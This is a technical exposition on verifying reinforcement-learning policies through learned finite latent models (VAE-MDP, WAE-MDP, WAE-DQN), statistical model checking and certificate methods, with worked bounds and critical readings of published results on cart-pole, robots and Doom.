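With N = 200 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000. Limiting the gap to 0.01 requires a transition loss of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. For cart-pole, the bound also gets worse as the policy improves, because better policies have longer episodes.

If the property is "fail before the reset", the same recursion gives a tighter bound. Both environments assign the reset state the value 0, so errors add up only within one episode, and their expected sum is N L_P:

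gap at the start ≤ N L_P

This bound holds even without discounting. Over 200 steps, keeping the gap within 0.01 requires a loss of at most 0.00005, which is a hundred times less demanding but still very small. The errors add up just as the disagreements between Farooq and Iqbal's trees and networks do.

Even this bound applies to the average over starting states. For the cart-pole tree that fails from only 12 of 100 million starts, a model that predicts no failures could satisfy a very strict bound.

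### Estimating the losses from runs

The reward loss is easy to estimate by comparing each observed reward with the model's prediction. The transition loss is harder to estimate because calculating the total variation distance at a state requires the real distribution of next states. A run through a continuous environment practically never visits the same state twice, so it shows only one next state for each state it visits.

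Delgrange and colleagues therefore use a larger quantity that they can estimate from a run. They compare the model's prediction with the one latent state that actually came next, which gives an error of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to it:

estimate of L_P = average of [ 1 − P̄( φ(sₜ₊₁) | φ(sₜ), āₜ ) ]

On average, this estimate is at least as large as the true loss, so bounds based on it are still valid, apart from sampling error. But it counts real randomness as error. If the next latent state depends on a fair coin toss and the model correctly gives each outcome probability ½, the true loss is 0 but the estimate is 0.5.

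Delgrange and colleagues argue that the true loss will often be lower than their estimates for this reason. In a deterministic environment such as cart-pole, however, the two are the same except at resets. Suppose that pushing right leads back to latent state 217 on 90% of visits to it and to state 218 on the other 10%, depending on where exactly the real state lies. A model with these frequencies has an average error of

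0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Each real state has only one possible successor, so 0.18 is also the true loss for this latent state and action. A model that always predicts 217 would have a loss of 0.10, but in that model the action would never lead out of state 217. The model with the lowest transition loss is therefore not always the most realistic.

The number of steps needed comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. To estimate both losses to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, a PAC guarantee, the run needs

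T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. The 4 appears because each of the two estimates can be too high or too low. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, this comes to about 33,400 steps, or 11 minutes of cart-pole time.

An error of 0.01 in the transition loss becomes an error of about 1 in the value gap, though, because the bound multiplies it by 99. Estimating the bound on the value gap itself to within 0.01 requires about 100 times the precision and so about 10,000 times as many steps. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues give

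T ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε² (1 − γ)²) ≈ 265 million

The figure is slightly below 10,000 × 33,400 because only an underestimate of the transition loss has to be ruled out. The run would take 61 days in real time, but a fast simulator could finish it much sooner. For returns, the 2021 theorem gives about 334 million steps to estimate the bound to within 1, on a scale of 100, with K = 100.

More steps make the estimate more precise but don't improve the model. If the transition loss is 0.2, the bound stays at about 20 no matter how long the run is.

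The number of steps required for the start of an episode depends on the estimated loss and episode length. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues suggest updating both estimates during the run and stopping once there is enough data. With 200-step episodes, a very small loss and the same ε, δ and γ, their calculation gives about 12 trillion steps. The tighter bound N L_P would require about a billion if the episode length is known.

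### Successive steps are not independent

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, but the steps of a run are correlated. A cart-pole state is almost the same as the one 0.02 seconds earlier, so if the model predicts badly in one state, it probably predicts badly in the next. The proof by Delgrange and colleagues treats the steps as independent draws from the stationary distribution "in the limit". After a long time each step has that distribution, but successive steps are still not independent.

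As an extreme example, suppose each episode lasts 10,000 steps and a random event at the start determines whether the model's predictions are good or bad throughout. A run of 33,400 steps then covers only three complete episodes and part of a fourth. The predictions could easily be good in all four, and the estimate would then miss the half of episodes where they are bad.

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues mention algorithms that draw states exactly from the stationary distribution, but their theorem still uses the steps of a single run. Counting episodes instead of steps is a simple remedy, because separate episodes are independent. Each episode's average loss is a number between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to these averages. If each episode lasts 200 steps, the 33,400 samples become 33,400 episodes, or 6.7 million steps, and the 265 million samples become 53 billion steps. These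 estimates are conservative, and the real requirement may be lower if the errors within an episode vary a lot.

### Ergodicity and labels

The stationary distribution must be the same from every starting state, a condition called ergodicity. Delgrange and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that learning runs in episodes, so the environment resets even after a failure such as a fallen pole. Without ergodicity, the guarantees hold only within sets of states that the system can never leave.

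If every episode lasts exactly 200 steps, the distribution of states repeats with each episode and never settles. This does not affect the bound, since the derivation requires only the long-run share of time spent in each region.

But restarting changes what a property means. If a policy has any chance of failing in an episode, it will eventually fail in one, so the undiscounted probability of ever reaching *fail* is 1. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether an event happens before the episode ends. For cart-pole, the property would be ¬*reset* U *fail*, and the latent model must include a label for the reset.

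The bounds also require every real state to have the same labels as its latent state. If one latent state contained both standing and fallen poles, the model would mislabel some of them, and the transition loss would not include that error. Delgrange and colleagues guarantee matching labels by writing each latent state as a string of bits, reserving one bit for each label, and copying the labels directly from the real state. This works as long as a program can determine the labels from the state. On a real machine, a faulty tilt sensor could still give a fallen pole the wrong label.

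### Rare states and changed conditions

The local losses are averages, so they can be small even when the model is badly wrong in states the policy rarely visits. Suppose one step in 100,000 starts with the pole about to fall, and the model always wrongly predicts a recovery there. The total variation distance is 1 in those states, but they add only 0.00001 to the transition loss and about 0.001 to the bound on the average gap. The bound is still correct, because the policy is rarely in such a state. But an engineer who used the model to check whether the policy can recover from a hard knock would get the wrong answer.

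Delgrange and colleagues chose this average to compare the model with the real environment in the states that the distilled policy is likely to reach, which is sensible for predicting ordinary operation. To account for knocks, one can add them to the simulator, so that the affected states become part of the stationary distribution, and estimate the losses again. The new estimates cover only the kinds of knocks that the simulator produces, at the frequency it produces them.

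The losses also apply only to the policy and environment that produced the runs. Retraining the policy changes the states it visits, and a heavier pole changes the transitions. After either change, engineers need new runs to estimate the losses, even if they keep the same latent model. Delgrange (2026) notes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that standard approaches usually assume fixed tasks and environments with little or no novelty.

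## Learning the finite model and the distilled policy

A bound based on one-step errors is useful only if we can find a latent model with small errors. Delgrange and colleagues proposed VAE-MDP, which learns the latent model and the distilled policy together from runs of the original network. It searches for a model that makes those runs as probable as possible. Two years later they replaced it with WAE-MDP, presented in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, which minimises the one-step errors more directly. On five standard tasks, both methods produced policies that earn about as much reward as the original networks, but the measured errors are so large that the bounds rule out no outcome. For a single property, simulating the policy and counting failures is usually better.

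### Encoding states as bits

In both methods, a neural network called the encoder computes the bits of each latent state, apart from those reserved for labels. In cart-pole, each latent state has nine bits, which allows 512 latent states. Three bits are labels that indicate whether the cart's position is unsafe, whether the pole's angle is unsafe, and whether the episode has just ended. The other six describe everything else, so all the safe states within an episode share at most 64 latent states. That is fewer than the 162 cells of the old Q-learning table, but the encoder can learn to put the boundaries between latent states where they matter for the policy.

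Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, needs outputs that change gradually, and a bit can only flip. Both methods therefore train with values between 0 and 1. In WAE-MDP, the encoder computes a score z for each bit and uses

1 / (1 + exp(−2z/λ))

where the temperature λ determines how sharply the value switches from 0 to 1. With λ = 2/3, a score of 0.5 gives 0.82. When the policy runs in the environment, the bit is simply 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The model that training optimises therefore differs slightly from the one that a verifier checks, which is one reason to measure the losses again at the end.

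### VAE-MDP: making the recorded runs probable

VAE-MDP runs the original policy and stores the transitions. For each one, the encoder converts the state and the next state into latent states. Several other networks then try to recover the real next state, the reward and the original policy's action from these latent states, while the latent model tries to predict the next latent state. Training minimises

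reconstruction error + rate

The reconstruction error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the networks assign to what happened. The rate measures how far the latent model's prediction is from the encoding of the real next state. The negative of their sum is a lower bound on the logarithm of the recorded runs' probability, so reducing the sum raises that bound. The exact probability is impractical to compute because it involves every sequence of latent states that could have produced a run.

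The distilled policy is the network that predicts the original policy's action from the latent state. If actions are continuous, the method also learns a small set of latent actions and the real action each one stands for. Five latent actions were enough for a lunar lander with two continuous controls.

The rate is closely related to the transition loss in the bounds. If the model gives probability p to the latent state that comes next, and the encoder is not random, the rate is −ln p and the measured loss is 1 − p. For p = 0.9 these are 0.105 and 0.1, and for p = 0.5 they are 0.69 and 0.5. The rate is always at least as large as the loss, so a low rate should mean a low loss. But the encoder is random during training, and the training states come from runs of the original policy, not the distilled one. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that training therefore does not guarantee a good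 model, and they measure the losses afterwards by running the distilled policy.

The distilled policy can also make mistakes that lead to states the original policy never visits, as with behavioural cloning. Their remedy resembles DAgger. At first, the distilled policy chooses half of the actions during data collection, and its share then falls gradually to zero. The original policy must be able to recover from the distilled policy's mistakes, so they also suggest training it from random starting states. They mixed the policies for two of the five tasks.

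### Posterior collapse

The easiest way to reduce the rate is to map every state to the same latent state. The model then always predicts the next latent state correctly, but the latent state carries no information. This failure, called posterior collapse, happened in cart-pole after only a few training steps when no countermeasures were used.

A collapsed model can look good if we consider only the transition loss. Suppose all safe cart-pole states share one latent state. The policy has to use the same action probabilities in all of them, so the pole soon falls, say after 20 steps on average. A latent model that predicts a fall with probability 0.05 at each step has a loss of about

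0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

That is less than a quarter of the loss of the cart-pole model published in 2023, but the policy is useless. Both papers therefore select models by return as well as loss.

VAE-MDP prevents collapse by changing what it minimises during the early part of training:

reconstruction error + β × rate − α × entropy

The entropy is highest when the encoder uses all latent states equally often. Training begins with β = 0 and α = 10, which ignores the rate and strongly rewards using the latent states evenly. After 10,000 steps, annealing gradually raises β towards 1 and lowers α towards 0, which restores the original objective. If α shrinks by 0.001% per step, it takes about 460,000 steps to fall from 10 to 0.1.

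Even with annealing, the cart-pole encoder used only two latent states when transitions were drawn from storage by ordinary sampling. Delgrange and colleagues therefore added prioritised replay, which draws some transitions more often than others. In cart-pole, a transition's priority is the number of steps so far divided by the number of times its latent state has come up. A transition has priority 2 if its latent state accounts for half of all steps, and 1,000 if it accounts for a thousandth. The probability of drawing a transition is proportional to the cube root of its priority, so a transition from the rarer state is about eight times as likely to be drawn as one from the more common state.

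These measures work, but they slow training. In cart-pole, the encoder was almost completely random for much of the first phase, and the policy had little to learn from. The distilled policy reached the original's performance only after around 400,000 steps.

### Why independent bits give the wrong probabilities

VAE-MDP also predicts each bit of the next latent state separately, which can produce badly wrong transition probabilities. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* gives an example with four latent states. The first bit means "goal", the second means "unsafe", and the third distinguishes two unsafe states. From the starting state 000, the probabilities for the next state are:

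| Next state | Bits | True probability | With independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 | 0 | 3/16 |
| Goal | 100 | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| Unsafe, first kind | 010 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| Unsafe, second kind | 011 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| States that do not exist | 001, 101, 110, 111 | 0 | 6/16 |

Each bit has the right probability of being 1 (1/2, 1/2 and 1/4), but multiplying these probabilities ignores that exactly one of the first two bits must be 1. For instance, the model gives staying at the start a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16 when it should be 0. It also gives a total probability of 1/4 to states that are both the goal and unsafe. The total variation distance between the two columns of probabilities is 9/16, so this one transition would have a loss of about 0.56 even after perfect training.

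To get around this, Delgrange and colleagues discarded the learned transition probabilities after training. They ran the environment for another 200,000 steps and counted how often each latent state followed another. WAE-MDP avoids the problem by predicting the bits in order, each depending on the ones before it. In the example, this gives exactly the true probabilities. The first bit is 1 with probability 1/2. If it is 1, the other two are 0. If it is 0, the second bit is 1, and the third is 1 with probability 1/2.

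### WAE-MDP: minimising the losses

WAE-MDP replaces likelihood with optimal transport, which means that it tries to minimise the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. One consists of the transitions that the original policy produces in the real environment, and the other of those that the distilled policy produces in the latent model. An upper bound on the distance between them leads to the objective

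reconstruction distance + L_R + β (W + L_P)

L_R and L_P are the reward and transition losses from the bounds. The reconstruction distance measures how much the states and actions recovered from the latent states differ from the real ones. W compares the encoded transitions of the original policy with those of the distilled policy in the latent model, so reducing W makes the two policies behave alike. The weight β is between 10 and 100 in the experiments, and W and L_P can have different weights.

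W and L_P are both Wasserstein distances, which are hard to compute directly. WAE-MDP estimates each one with an additional network, trained to make its average output differ as much as possible between the two distributions. The output may not change by more than the distance between the inputs. Under this limit, the largest difference in averages equals the Wasserstein distance. The additional networks are updated at every step and the rest of the model only every 5 to 20 steps, so that the estimates stay current as the model changes. If an additional network doesn't reach the largest difference, its estimate is too low, so a low value during training does not yet guarantee a small distance.

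The losses in this objective are also averages over the states the original policy visits, while the bounds require averages over the states the distilled policy visits. The two averages are equal if the distilled policy generates the training runs. Otherwise, W only helps to reduce the difference between them, and the final guarantee again depends on losses measured by running the distilled policy.

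WAE-MDP does not need annealing or prioritised replay to prevent collapse. In VAE-MDP, the rate pulls each state's encoding towards the model's prediction. WAE-MDP instead matches the overall distribution of latent states to a target in which every bit that isn't a label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An encoder that used only one latent state would produce a distribution far from that target.

### Results on five tasks

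The experiments for both methods, from 2021 and 2023, used policies trained with standard deep reinforcement learning on five tasks: *CartPole*, *MountainCar* (the car in the valley), *Acrobot* (the two-link arm), *LunarLander* and *Pendulum*. For each task, the researchers trained five latent models with different random seeds and measured each distilled policy's return over 30 episodes.

WAE-MDP matched or exceeded the original policy's return on all five tasks. It was up to ten times faster than VAE-MDP, which sometimes needed its whole training budget. When the distilled policies performed similarly, WAE-MDP's losses were about the same or lower. WAE-MDP still needs tuning. The search covered more than a dozen parameters, and the best temperatures and weights differed between tasks.

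For verification, the researchers chose the model with the best compromise between return and losses for each task. These are the results with γ = 0.99. The bound is 99 times the transition loss:

| Task | State variables | Latent states | Transition loss | Bound on gap in failure value | Computed failure value | Measured gap in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 | 3.71 |
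| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 | 2.84 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 | 2.22 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 | 0.04 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 | 4.33 |

The number of latent states is also a compromise. More states allow a finer policy, but a full table of transition probabilities grows with the square of their number. VAE-MDP originally used 65,536 latent states and five actions for the lunar lander, so a full table would have about 21 billion entries. The 2023 experiments used 16,384 states and three actions, or about 800 million entries, to make verification easier.

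They also found it laborious to distill policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots. They interpret a failed distillation as a sign that the original policy is not robust. This is plausible, since a policy that needs a different action after every tiny change in the state cannot work with a few thousand latent states. But the latent model may also be too coarse for a task that requires precise control, so a failed distillation doesn't prove that the original policy is fragile.

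### What the published losses guarantee

All five bounds are vacuous, because two failure values can differ by at most 1. To limit the average gap to 0.05, the transition loss would have to be about 0.0005, which is 260 times lower than the lunar lander's and 790 times lower than cart-pole's. The tighter bound for failures before a reset, N × L_P, does not help either, since it gives 80 for cart-pole episodes of 200 steps.

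At one point, Delgrange and colleagues treat measured losses between 0.2 and 0.6 as direct bounds on the difference in value. Under their theorem, the bounds are 99 times larger at this discount factor.

The true gap may still be small. For cart-pole, the bound on the gap in returns is about 4,000, although no two returns can differ by more than 100. The measured gap was 3.71. This measurement compares the average return of real runs with the value computed for the latent start state, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. It is not a guarantee, but it suggests that the bound greatly overstates the error.

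One reason is that the measured transition loss counts randomness as error, so the true loss can be much lower. This does not apply to cart-pole, where the two losses agree except at resets.

More important for cart-pole is that the bound treats every wrong prediction as if it confused a safe state with a failure. In practice, the model will often confuse two neighbouring latent states with almost the same failure value, which does little harm. We can use this to get a tighter bound. Let v̄ be the computed failure value of each latent state. At every step of a run, compare the value of the latent state that came next with the average value the model predicted:

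average gap ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × average of | v̄(φ(s′)) − Ē[ v̄(s̄′) ] |

The derivation is the same as for the original bound, but it stops before the step that replaces the difference in values with the total variation distance. Suppose the transition loss is 0.4, but the latent states that the model confuses always have failure values within 0.001 of each other. The average on the right is then at most 0.0004, and the bound falls from 39.6 to 0.04. The published results do not include this quantity, but anyone with the model could estimate it from the same runs.

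### What a failure value of 0.032 means

For cart-pole, the verified property concerns reaching an unsafe state before the episode ends. The limits are stricter than the environment's own: 1.5 metres instead of 2.4 for the cart, and 0.15 radians (8.6°) instead of 12° for the pole. A policy can therefore earn a perfect reward and still fail this property. (The printed definitions cover only positive positions and angles, but presumably they refer to absolute values.)

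The failure value of 0.032 is discounted, so the failure probability depends on when failures happen. If they all happen in the first few steps, the probability is about 3%. With episodes of 200 steps, it is about 7% if the risk is the same at every step, and 24% if every failure happens at the last step. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* gives no episode limit for cart-pole. With the newer limit of 500 steps, a constant risk would mean a failure probability of about 15%, and the discounted value alone would be consistent even with a probability of 100%.

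The pendulum's value of 0.035 is even easier to misread. Its property is violated only if the pendulum is outside the safe region when the episode ends, so every failure is discounted over the whole episode. If every episode lasts 200 steps, a value of 0.035 means that 26% of episodes fail. But the state doesn't include the number of steps so far, so the latent model can only represent the time limit as a random reset. If it resets with probability 1/200 at each step, some episodes end early and are discounted less, and the same value corresponds to a failure rate of about 11%. An undiscounted probability over a stated number of steps would have been much easier to interpret.

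The measured gap in return is also a reason not to take the failure value of 0.032 too literally. On a scale of 100, the gap of 3.71 is an error of 3.7%, slightly more than the failure value itself. Returns and failure values measure different things, but a model with an error this large in one may well have a similar error in the other.

### Simulating the policy instead

A latent model requires runs of the real environment or a simulator, and anyone who has a simulator can also estimate the failure probability by running the policy and counting failures. Each run gives a 1 for a failure and a 0 otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of independent runs needed to estimate the probability to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, is

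n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, this is about 30,000 runs. At 200 steps per run, that is 6 million steps of cart-pole, which take 33 hours in real time and far less in a simulator. If the policy never fails in 528 runs, that is enough to show with the same confidence that its failure probability is below 1%.

This is hard to improve on with a latent model. The result is an undiscounted probability with no factor of 99, and counting whole episodes avoids the problem of correlated steps. Engineers can also test the original network this way, whereas the bounds for a latent model apply only to the distilled policy. Like those bounds, though, the result is only an average over starting states.

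### SMC-ES: repairing a policy until it passes

Statistical model checking uses simulated runs to test whether the probability of violating a property is below a given limit. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, use it to train a neural network until it passes such a test. A scenario in their method consists of a starting state and all the random disturbances during a run. Training works as follows:

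1. Choose a small, varied set of scenarios.
2. Train the network on them with an evolutionary strategy. This makes random changes to the weights, runs the changed networks, and moves the weights in the direction that improved the results.
3. Test the trained network on new random scenarios. A scenario counts as a failure if the network enters an unsafe state or earns less than a chosen minimum reward.
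4. If there are failures, add those scenarios to the training set and train again, now on the worst results instead of the average. Otherwise stop.

The final policy has a PAC guarantee that, with 99% confidence, it violates the requirements in at most 1% of scenarios. This holds for a network of any size because the test depends only on the network's behaviour.

Repeated testing could undermine this guarantee, since a bad policy might eventually pass by luck. In principle, a single test at these settings needs only 459 runs without a failure. But Curcio and colleagues require well over 1,000, and a policy that fails in 1% of scenarios has only a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 runs. Even over 200 such tests, the chance of a policy this bad passing at least one would be below 1%.

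They tested the method on simulated robots, the kind of task that was laborious for WAE-MDP. For a humanoid that has to run without falling, the policy passed with a minimum reward of 12,240. The best competing algorithm had a published average of 11,888, without a guarantee. On three other robots, SMC-ES's guaranteed minimum was 8% to 36% below the best published average. SMC-ES also found policies for six tasks in which a robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit, and all six passed.

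By contrast, only six of 25 official pre-trained policies for four robots passed the safety part of the test. Training gave these policies a bonus for staying upright but did not require them to do so in 99% of runs.

Curcio and colleagues also trained new policies with 1% random noise in the sensors and motors, and all of these policies passed too. The minimum reward fell to 10,978 for the humanoid and from 6,482 to 4,722 for a two-legged walker. The researchers have not yet tried the policies on physical robots.

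The method requires a lot of computation. The humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, which would be about 10,900 hours on a single core. Ordinary algorithms needed 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor. The guarantee is also weaker than some descriptions of it. Curcio and colleagues write that the humanoid never falls whatever its initial state, but their test allows a fall in up to one scenario in 100. Lowering this limit to one in a million would require about 4.6 million runs without a failure for each successful test.

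### What a latent model offers in return

Engineers can reuse recorded runs to check many properties without running the policy again, so they don't need a latent model for this unless a property extends beyond the end of a run. Estimating 100 failure probabilities to within 0.01, with 99.5% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate, takes about 53,000 runs, compared with about 30,000 for a single probability.

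A latent model is more useful for finding where a policy is at risk of failing. Value iteration computes a failure value for every latent state, not just the initial one, and the networks that map latent states back to real ones can show roughly what each latent state represents. An engineer can take the latent states with the highest failure values, start the simulator from the corresponding real states, and see whether the policy fails there. This works even if the bounds are vacuous, because a failure in the simulator doesn't depend on the latent model being accurate.

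The model can also contain a path to failure that is too rare to appear in any recorded run, even though each of its steps occurred separately. The path's computed probability could be one in a billion, which no realistic number of simulated runs could confirm. But the accuracy of that probability depends on how accurate the model is in states that the policy rarely visits, and those states count least in the average losses.

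A model checker can search a latent model for a better policy, whereas recorded runs only show what the existing policy did. If it finds one, engineers have to measure the losses again for the new policy. A later method, WAE-DQN, learns the latent model and the policy together, so there is no finished network to distill.

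## Training verifiable policies directly and combining them

WAE-DQN trains the policy on latent states from the beginning, so the policy in the verified model is the one that reinforcement learning produced rather than a distilled copy. Delgrange and colleagues use it to train policies for short tasks, such as leaving a room by a chosen door, and then compute a plan that combines them. The combined policies often succeed at tasks that are too long for ordinary training, but the formal bounds are still vacuous.

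### Learning the policy and the model together

WAE-DQN combines WAE-MDP, which learns the latent model, with DQN, a standard form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Both parts share one embedding function φ. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, set out the procedure:

1. Map the current state s to its latent state φ(s). Take the action with the highest Q-value there or, with a small probability, a random action. Store the transition.
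2. Draw a sample of stored transitions, and adjust the latent model and φ to reduce the WAE-MDP losses, including the transition loss.
3. Draw another sample, and adjust the Q-network and φ to bring Q(φ(s), a) closer to r + γ max_b Q(φ(s′), b).

The two updates to φ can conflict, because merging states makes prediction easier but the Q-network needs φ to separate states that require different actions. Every change to φ also changes what the Q-network's inputs mean. To keep training stable, WAE-DQN computes the targets in step 3 with older, slowly changing copies of both the Q-network and φ.

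The final policy has the same bounds as a distilled one, including the bound for the start of an episode. Engineers again have to run the policy to measure the transition loss. The bounds limit the error in the computed success probability but don't ensure that this probability is high.

### Rooms, doors and a planner

Reinforcement learning struggles with long tasks when the reward comes only at the end, because random exploration rarely gets that far. Delgrange and colleagues therefore divide the environment into rooms. The engineer supplies a map of which rooms connect and a simulator for each room. For each door in each room, WAE-DQN trains a policy to leave by that door without entering a bad state. Whenever the agent enters a room, a planner chooses a door, and the policy for that door controls the agent until it leaves. A "room" can also be a stage of a task. For a pole that starts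 hanging down, one policy could swing it up and another could balance it.

The planner has to remember which door the agent entered through. Suppose the goal lies east of a room with a pit. The policy for the east door falls into the pit if the agent enters from the west, but not if it enters from the north. An agent coming from the west should therefore leave by the north door, come back in, and then head east. A planner without memory would have to choose the same door both times, so the agent would fall into the pit if that door were east and go back and forth forever if it were north. Delgrange and colleagues prove that remembering the previous room is enough to plan optimally with the given policies.

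The planner's model therefore needs only one state for each way of entering a room, plus one for failure. A 3-by-3 grid of rooms with doors between all neighbours has 24 such entries, however complicated the rooms are inside. The probability of moving from one entry to the next is the discounted success value that the latent model gives for the chosen policy.

Discounted values multiply along a route because the discount factors do. If the agent takes i steps to leave one room and j steps to leave the next, then γⁱ × γʲ = γⁱ⁺ʲ, which is the discount for the whole route. For example, suppose that the policy in room 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes 20 steps, and the policy in room 2 succeeds with probability 0.8 and takes 30. With γ = 0.99:

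room 1: 0.9 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.736

room 2: 0.8 × 0.99³⁰ = 0.592

both: 0.736 × 0.592 = 0.72 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.436

The undiscounted probability of success is 0.72. A planner that maximises the discounted value can choose the wrong route if reliability matters more than speed. A second route that takes 100 steps and succeeds with probability 0.95 has a discounted value of only 0.348, so the planner would choose the faster route and fail in 28% of runs instead of 5%.

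Multiplication also requires that the starting state in a new room depend only on the door the agent came through. If an enemy can follow the agent from room to room, what happened in one room affects the chances in the next, and the product is only an approximation.

### Carrying the guarantee over to the whole route

Each transition loss is an average over the states that the policy visited in training. In training, the agent may start anywhere in a room, but under the planner it always starts at a door, so it visits different states. Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound for the combined policy that accounts for this:

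gap at the start ≤ N (L_I + K L_P) / (1 − γ)

N is the average episode length, and L_P is now an average over rooms and doors. The entrance loss L_I is the average error in predicting the latent state in which the agent enters a room. K depends on how much the starting states in training differ from those under the planner. Training must also cover every state that can come up later.

The theorem justifies training rooms separately, since the gap disappears as both losses approach 0. But K can be enormous. The 2024 paper's formula for K raises the largest ratio between the two sets of entry probabilities to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.01 and 10,000 states, K is about 10⁴³.

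### Results in a grid world and in Doom

The first test environment is a grid world with nine rooms of 20 by 20 cells and 11 moving adversaries, some of which chase the agent. The second is an eight-room map in the video game Doom, where the agent sees the screen image and a few numbers such as its speed and health. Because the rooms are similar, Delgrange and colleagues trained only four policies per environment, one for each direction, instead of one for each door of every room.

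They also trained DQN on the whole nine-room grid task, with extra rewards for getting closer to the goal. DQN had three life points instead of the room policies' one, and a time limit five times as long. It learned to avoid adversaries better but struggled to reach the goal. The comparison mainly shows the benefit of dividing the task, because DQN had neither the map nor the shorter tasks.

These are the results for the combined policies. For the larger grids and the more crowded Doom maps, the researchers kept the same four policies:

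| Environment | Rooms | Life points | Adversaries | Observed success rate | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 9 | 1 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid world | 9 | 3 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid world | 25 | 3 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid world | 25 | 5 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid world | 49 | 7 | 47 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
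| Doom | 8 | – | 8 | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 14 | 0.78 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 20 | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The policies transferred well to 25 rooms but not to 49. The Doom predictions are good, with errors of at most about 26%. Delgrange and colleagues also call the grid-world predictions consistent with the observations, noting that they lie between the success rate and the observed discounted value. But the model is predicting the discounted value, and its prediction in the second row is 43 times the observed value. That prediction, 0.434, would correspond to reaching the goal in about 83 steps even if every run succeeded. The same calculation gives about 420 steps for the successful runs, so the latent model seems to greatly underestimate how long the agent needs.

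The formal bounds would not have revealed this error. The upper estimates of the transition loss range from 0.48 to 0.78 in the grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 in Doom. With γ = 0.99, even the lowest estimate gives a bound of about 32 on the average gap for a single policy in its training environment. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, in *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, acknowledge that the bounds are "currently quite conservative". The losses were lower on average in Doom, where the predictions were better, but two environments are too few to show that a lower loss reliably indicates better predictions.

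### Certificates when the dynamics are known

If the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise are known, a learner can produce a proof along with each policy. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, do this with a method called CLAPS. For each subtask, it trains a policy and a certificate function M, which is also a neural network. M plays a similar role to the barrier certificates for programs, but it allows for noise. It must satisfy these conditions for some λ > 1, δ > 0 and c < 1:

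M(x) ≥ 0 for every state x

M(x) ≤ 1 for every permitted start

M(x) ≥ λ for every unsafe state

M(x) ≥ δ for every state outside the target

E[ M(next state) ] ≤ c M(x) for every state outside the target with M(x) ≤ λ

The last condition allows M to rise in some runs as long as it falls on average. Suppose M is 0.8 now, and in the next step it will be 0.4 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1. The average is 0.66, which is less than 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, so the condition holds for c = 0.99.

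Together, the conditions guarantee a probability of at least 1 − 1/λ that a run reaches the target without entering an unsafe state. M starts at 1 or below and its average never rises, so M can reach λ in at most a fraction 1/λ of runs. If it did so in more, those runs alone would bring the average above 1. The other runs can't stay outside the target forever, because M would have to keep shrinking on average but can't fall below δ there.

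Žikelić and colleagues tightened this bound. If M can change only a little per step, a run needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state, and the average of M shrinks by the factor c at each step. The probability of success is therefore at least 1 − cᴺ/λ. For λ = 100 and typical values from their experiments, this raises the guarantee from 99% to about 99.86%.

CLAPS divides a long task into a graph of regions and tries to certify a policy for each connection. The target region of one policy is the starting region of the next. Each certified bound holds from every state in the starting region, so the bounds can be multiplied regardless of what happened earlier in the run. Unlike the planner for rooms, CLAPS does not have to estimate how the agent enters each region.

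In the test, a point moves through nine rooms under random noise and must not touch the walls. A single policy for the whole task sometimes hit them, and the method found no certificate for it. CLAPS had up to four hours for each subtask and certified nine of them, with probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best complete route has three subtasks:

0.723 × 0.615 × 0.745 ≈ 0.33

This guarantee holds without discounting or a time limit. It is probably far too pessimistic, since none of the plotted runs along this route hit a wall, but it does not rule out a failure rate of 67%. Proving a 99% success rate for the whole route would require proving about 99.7% for each subtask. The system is also very small, with two state variables and simple, fully known dynamics, whereas WAE-DQN needs only a simulator and can work with screen images.

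### Safe policy improvement with a learned model

Changing a policy normally means measuring the model's losses again. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the bounds to new policies that are close to the old one. "SPI" stands for safe policy improvement, where "safe" means that an update does not reduce the return by more than a known amount, not that the policy avoids unsafe states.

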